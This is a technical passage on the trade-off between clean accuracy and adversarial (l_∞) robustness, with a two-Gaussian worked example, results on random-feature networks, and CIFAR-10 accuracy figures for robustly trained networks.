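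With l_∞ distances, the same classes can force a choice between low ordinary error and low worst-case error. Let μ = (2, 1), with unit variances and ε = 0.5. A classifier along μ has an ordinary error of 1.3% and a worst-case error of 30.9%. One that uses only the first coordinate has an ordinary error of 2.3% but a worst-case error of 28.3%. The second coordinate helps on clean data, but using it lets an l_∞ attacker change a second input without reducing the change to the first.

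Larger models do not necessarily remove the trade-off. Mehrabi and colleagues also studied two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer of 250 to 1,000 units, using a first-order approximation of the worst-case loss. Both losses fell as the network grew, but the trade-off between them remained.

For image classifiers, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images from robust training depends heavily on the amount of training data. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, and three robust networks of the same design score between 92.2% and 93.7%. At least two of those three had millions of synthetic training images. The original TRADES network, which was trained only on the CIFAR-10 images, reaches 84.9%. Mehrabi and colleagues cite experiments with very little data in which adversarial training even improved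 accuracy on unaltered inputs.
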